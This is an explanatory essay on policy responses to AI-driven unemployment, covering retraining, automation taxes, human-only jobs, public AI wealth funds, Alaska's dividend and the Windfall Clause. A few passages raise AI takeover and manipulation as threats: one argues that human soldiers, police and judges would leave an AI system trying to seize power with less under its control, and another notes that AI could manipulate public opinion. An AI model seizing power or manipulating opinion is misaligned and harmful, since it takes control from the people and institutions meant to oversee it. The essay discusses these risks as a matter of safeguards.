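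Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, is the closest precedent for a national response to AI. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37 per cent of participants who trained found work in the occupation they had trained for, though the others may still have found jobs. In a separate study, Hyman estimated the programme's effect using differences in how lenient officials were when deciding which groups of workers qualified. Workers who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

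Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The evidence is more favourable than they suggest, though it does not support retraining everyone. Edwards (2026) suggests that people who have searched for work without success should meet a counsellor and choose between options such as retraining, help moving somewhere with more jobs, and help starting a business. This fits the Labor Department's finding that individual help did more than training funds.

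For graduates, a lack of experience may be a bigger obstacle to finding work than a lack of training. In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) propose national service for young people, who cannot get the experience employers require without first having a job. The proposal is well suited to the recent fall in hiring of young workers.

All of these programmes work only if jobs exist for the people who complete them. If an AI system could learn a new occupation faster than a person could finish a two-year course, the graduate would have no advantage over the machine. Education would no longer lead to paid work, though it would still be worth having for other reasons.

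### Slowing or steering automation

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 clerks and AI can replace half of them. About 50 clerks retire or leave each year. The bank could make the change over ten years without dismissing anyone, but making it in one year would mean dismissing about 450 people, who would then all look for work at once.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo conclude in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022) that a government can improve overall welfare by taxing automation and gradually removing the tax. Changing occupation takes time, so a technology does more harm when it spreads quickly. However, the tax delays cheaper goods and services, and a country that acts alone may lose business to others. The tax is most useful when automation is fast and the people it displaces can move into other work.

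If redundancy were lasting, a temporary tax would only postpone the loss of work, but the delay could give a country time to set up another source of income. A permanent tax high enough to preserve most jobs would be extremely expensive. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, a country that did without machines would give up 99 per cent of its income.

Governments can also stop encouraging automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. A firm might therefore replace a worker with a machine that costs slightly more before tax but less after tax. Removing this advantage would mostly discourage "so-so" automation, which does little for productivity. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

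In their paper *Building Pro-Worker AI*, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also argue that companies should build AI that makes human expertise more necessary instead of replacing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). For example, a tool that helped an electrician diagnose unusual faults could let her do work that used to need an engineer. Governments could encourage such tools by funding research and by buying them for schools and hospitals.

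Tools that assist workers can still reduce the number of jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents who received suggestions from an AI system. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and new agents improved most. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13 per cent fewer agents.

The history of human-computer chess teams suggests that tools that need a person will become harder to design as AI becomes more capable. Steering AI development toward such tools could prolong the period in which people are needed, but it could not prevent lasting redundancy if AI became better at every part of the work.

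### Slowing adoption or slowing development

Slowing the use of AI to protect workers is different from slowing the development of more powerful AI for safety. A law that stopped hospitals from replacing nurses with AI would not stop a company from training a system it could not control. Employers could still replace more people with existing models during a pause in training, and even AI that always obeyed its owners could make workers redundant.

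Raimondo opposes slowing AI development as an answer to job losses. Someone could agree with her and still support a slowdown to give researchers more time to make AI safe. Policies to protect jobs and policies to slow development do affect each other, since a heavy tax on using AI would leave companies with less money to develop it, and slower development would give workers longer to adjust.

Anthropic, which stands to gain from the spread of AI, proposes to "buy time" by making the economy more flexible. Its recommendations cover AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. For its milder unemployment scenario, it suggests training grants, wage insurance and looser occupational licensing, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

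### Jobs reserved for humans

Licensing makes it harder for a displaced worker to enter a new trade, but it can also keep AI out. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, which reserved that work for licensed professionals. Governments can also set minimum staffing levels. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary hospital wards. Hospitals hired more nurses as a result, although studies disagree about whether patients did better.

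An article for Brookings describes a possible future with small school classes, unhurried nurses and care work done entirely by people. As long as human work is still needed, the main cost of rules requiring this would be the extra wages, which taxpayers and patients would pay. Those wages would be worth paying if children and patients benefited.

A law can also preserve a job that few people value. Oregon made most petrol stations employ attendants for more than 70 years, until it changed the law in 2023 to let drivers fill their own tanks. A ban on AI teachers would be much harder to defend if children learned more from them, and parents might pay for the AI anyway.

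Jobs reserved by law for humans could survive even if AI made human labour permanently redundant, because they would not depend on people being cheaper than machines. But they could not support everyone. The United States has about 7 million nurses and schoolteachers, so doubling their number would add about 7 million jobs in a country where about 165 million people work.

The strongest reason to reserve some jobs for people is to keep workers who can refuse orders, rather than to protect wages. A law could require soldiers, police officers, judges and power-station engineers to be human, even if everyone else lived on a monthly payment. An AI system that tried to seize power would then also start with less under its control.

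Such a law would have to require more than a person's presence, because an officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day, with no time to question them, is not much of a check. Where the officers came from would also matter, as Bahrain's use of foreign police showed. The rule would be hardest to maintain in armies, because a government that expected its rivals to use faster, fully automated forces would be under great pressure to drop it.

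## Would owning a share of AI protect people better than a payment?

Owning part of the AI economy would probably protect people's incomes better than a monthly payment, because their share would grow in value as the AI economy grew. It would do less to protect their power, because a government that holds the shares for its people can keep the income, as Alaska's did with half of its oil dividend in 2016. Governments have also taken savings that people held in their own names. People would therefore still need courts and elections strong enough to make a government keep its promises.

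### How payments can leave people weaker

People who had lost their wages would need the government to look after them just as it was losing its reasons to do so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution only shifts the burden from the economy to the state.

Suppose a government collects 30 units of tax, of which 25 come from people's wages and spending. If most people stopped working, it would soon run out of money. After automation, it collects all 30 from AI companies and pays 15 to the public. People then live entirely on these payments and have nothing the government needs that they could withhold. The payments might continue for decades, but if the government stopped them, people could do little about it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine similarly warn that any arrangement in which people have no power may be unstable in the long run.

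The objection also applies to a state-owned fund. Its income would reach the government first and would not depend on anyone's work, much like oil revenue. Shares in people's own names would partly restore the government's dependence on its citizens, because it would have to tax them again. But European kings bargained with taxpayers because taking money by force was difficult, whereas a modern government could deduct tax from dividends before anyone received them.

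### A public fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI-driven growth and pass the proceeds directly to citizens. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". By then, White House officials had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year, according to reports cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI would donate shares, and the returns could pay a dividend to households. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that industry sources expected stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, and that the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold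 them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026) cites a July report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had considered giving the government 5 per cent.

OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Five per cent of that is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value annually, each person would receive about $6 a year. Such a stake could not replace anyone's wages unless OpenAI became vastly more valuable or many other companies joined in.

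Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger stake. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 per cent of its value annually.

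The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the companies paid dividends worth 1 per cent of their market value, each person would get about $200. Roll Call said the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Even if it passed, companies might challenge it in court as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

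Sanders also wants the fund to give the public control. A seven-member commission would vote with the fund's shares and could block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

Government ownership of AI companies would give officials a great deal of power over AI, which would help the public only as long as the public could replace those officials. In China, state investment in AI companies often gives the government a say in their decisions, but citizens cannot vote that government out. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the state would also have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but if millions of voters'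 dividends depended on a few companies, politicians might still protect those companies from competitors or costly safety rules.

The same conflict of interest may explain why AI companies like the idea. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. By contrast, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that public stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook.

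### Shares and compute in people's own names

Altman's first detailed plan was an American Equity Fund that would distribute money and shares to every citizen over 18 each year (Altman, 2021). Large companies would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash.

He estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. American companies were worth about $50 trillion at the time and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed both would double and the tax would reduce their value by 15 per cent, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

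A tax paid in shares is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because a company can record its profits abroad but can't easily hide its shares. Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to set the range of allowed tax rates, mainly to stop people from repeatedly voting themselves more money. A minimum rate in the amendment could also stop a later government from cutting people off.

In 2024 Altman suggested on a podcast that people might instead receive a "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power behind a future model that they could use, sell or give away. A share of all compute would be much safer than a fixed amount, whose price would fall as chips improved. In the earlier example, compute earned 990 of the economy's 1,000 units and workers together earned 10. If those workers also owned 1 per cent of the compute, their income would nearly double. Their income from compute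 would keep growing with the economy, while their wages stayed the same.

Other plans in 2026 involved personal holdings. Trump officials discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned "universal capital accounts" as an alternative to basic income. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned for an "AI dividend", arguing that AI companies had used people's collective intellectual property and owed them "royalty checks", according to Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026).

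Personal shares might not give people much control over the companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has a majority of the votes because his shares carry extra voting rights. People may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and a small group of insiders ended up with the most valuable firms. Altman would therefore ban people from selling or borrowing against their future distributions, though not from selling shares they had already received.

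### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise in advance to share any profits it later makes. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which AI companies pledge to give away part of any profits that reach a substantial fraction of world output. In one illustration, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

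World output is about $115 trillion a year. A company that earned 2 per cent of it, or $2.3 trillion, would owe about $240 billion, which is roughly $30 for each person on Earth. That is far too little to live on. But the money could go to people the American proposals leave out, those in countries with no AI companies to tax.

Companies have little reason to refuse the contract while such profits seem unlikely, and signing could win them goodwill. They would have much more reason to escape it once the profits arrived. In 2019, for example, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and promised anything beyond that to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced those limits with ordinary shares, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

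In exchange, the non-profit received a stake that was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), while the foundation's grants that year came to about $41 million. Its giving may grow, since it had held the new shares for only two months by then. But the public had no vote on the change and has no right to demand a payment from the foundation. A Windfall Clause would be stronger if several governments also signed it and could sue a company that broke it.

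### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Many supporters of an AI fund use Alaska's Permanent Fund as their model. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a fund whose principal the government can invest but not spend. An ordinary law, not the constitution, created the yearly dividend.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state soon had a deficit of more than $3 billion. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that legislators had approved for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

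State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. The state's constitution generally forbids setting aside revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for dividends paid from it. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

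In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay full dividends and return the money Walker had withheld, but they did not get the old dividend back because legislators wanted much of the money for public services. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive. In 2025 it was only $1,000, even though the fund held more than $89 billion.

Alaska's government saved the fund and spent the money on services such as schools, so it did not abandon its people. But it closed the deficit in a way that was especially hard on the poor. A family of four lost about $4,100, which was 14 per cent of a $30,000 income and 1.4 per cent of a $300,000 income. An income tax, which Alaska does not have, would have taken more from the richer family.

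Sanders's fund would have the same weakness. His bill authorises yearly payments, but Congress would still have to approve the money each time.

### Constitutional rights and personal accounts

Alaska could have protected the dividend by writing it into its constitution. India's constitution once guaranteed tax-free payments to the country's former princes in return for giving up their states when they joined India after 1947. In 1970 the government tried to end the payments by withdrawing its recognition of the princes, but the Supreme Court stopped it. Indira Gandhi then won a large majority in the 1971 election, and parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments that December.

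The princes had exchanged their power for an income, and they lost the income about 20 years later. But there were only a few hundred of them, and most voters resented their privileges. A payment to everyone would be much harder to abolish while elections were free. If the US constitution guaranteed the payment, removing that guarantee would also need the support of three-quarters of the states.

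A government can also take shares that people hold in their own names, though these might feel safer. In late 2010, for example, Hungary's government told about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state or lose their right to a future state pension. Nearly all moved their savings, and the state gained assets worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. Parliament had just limited the constitutional court's power to strike down laws on public finances.

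A company can also reduce what people own without taking any of their shares. If citizens hold half of a company's million shares and it issues another million to its founders for almost nothing, the citizens' stake falls to a quarter. The company could also move its best AI system into a new company in which the citizens have no stake. Shareholders can sue over such moves, provided the courts are independent. Altman's plan would offset some of the damage by giving people new shares every year. Under Sanders's bill, companies would hand over shares only once, so the commission would have to use its votes to prevent dilution.

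The main advantage of personal accounts is that a government can only take them away openly. Alaska's governor cut the dividend by changing one item in a budget, but taking shares from millions of people requires a new law and gives each of them a reason to sue. A constitutional entitlement, however, covers people who sold their shares or were born after the government gave out shares. A country could use both, so that a government would have to remove two protections to leave people with nothing.

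Owning assets abroad, as Norway does through its oil fund, protects a country if its own AI companies fail. It also lets a country with no AI companies share in the profits of foreign ones. But it makes the owners dependent on foreign governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves.

### Safeguards for political power

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing. Governments could track the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major company decisions it makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These figures could reveal a change too slow to notice from one year to the next.

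They would be hard to interpret, though. An AI system that makes most of a hospital's purchases does not weaken anyone if managers understand its choices and can overrule it. A more direct test would be a regular drill in which a ministry tried to work without AI for a week. If it failed, its officials would no longer be able to take back control.

The researchers also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and rules requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand. But they doubt that giving voters more direct control would be enough. If AI could manipulate public opinion, a government that followed every change in opinion would be easier to manipulate.

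Spreading access to AI might also protect people by giving them abilities that the powerful cannot monopolise. Drago and Laine compare AI to ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, but iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. They want AI to be more like iron, giving ordinary people tools to earn a living and compete with established companies.

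The comparison works only if widely available AI is nearly as good as the best. A shopkeeper with an AI assistant will struggle against a company that runs a million of them on better chips. Wide access to very capable systems would also help people who want to build weapons or attack computer networks, so Drago and Laine also call for technology that guards against catastrophes.

OpenAI argues in a policy paper that access to AI should be as basic as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Yet the company lobbied California's governor to veto a 2024 safety bill that included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* points out. OpenAI may have objected to other parts of the bill.

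Finally, people could have AI delegates that represent their interests where humans are too slow to take part. A delegate could read a 2,000-page budget overnight, warn a disabled man that the budget would cut his support, and negotiate with other people's delegates over a better version. This would help people who cannot afford lawyers or lobbyists.

But a delegate has to be loyal to the person it represents, and the company that built it might not want that. Rich people could also buy better delegates. Even an excellent delegate cannot give its client bargaining power, just as a good lawyer cannot win in a court that always sides with the government. Delegates would be most useful where elections and courts still worked.

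### Do people have to act while they still have jobs?

Workers in 2026 can still strike, and governments still need their taxes. People who worry about redundancy therefore argue that the public has to win ownership and political safeguards before it loses this bargaining power. Drago and Laine hope that AI will eventually help people cooperate and build better institutions, but they expect it to replace workers first.

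Votes and norms may outlast the need for workers. Pensioners have kept their influence without working, and Alaskans' attachment to their dividend protected it for decades. In 1999 legislators asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. 83 per cent said no, and politicians left the dividend alone for another 17 years. The 2026 proposals also suggest that electoral pressure can work before mass redundancy arrives, since politicians as different as Trump and Sanders have taken up the idea of a public stake.

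This is good evidence that people would not lose everything as soon as their work lost its value, but weaker evidence that their votes would protect them forever. Alaska abandoned its norm when the state ran short of money, and no democracy has yet had machines as its soldiers and officials.

Even if votes do last, it makes sense to start early, because companies are more willing to share profits they do not yet have and a fund takes a long time to build. Under Altman's plan, transferring half of a company to the public would take about 27 years, even if nobody sold a share.
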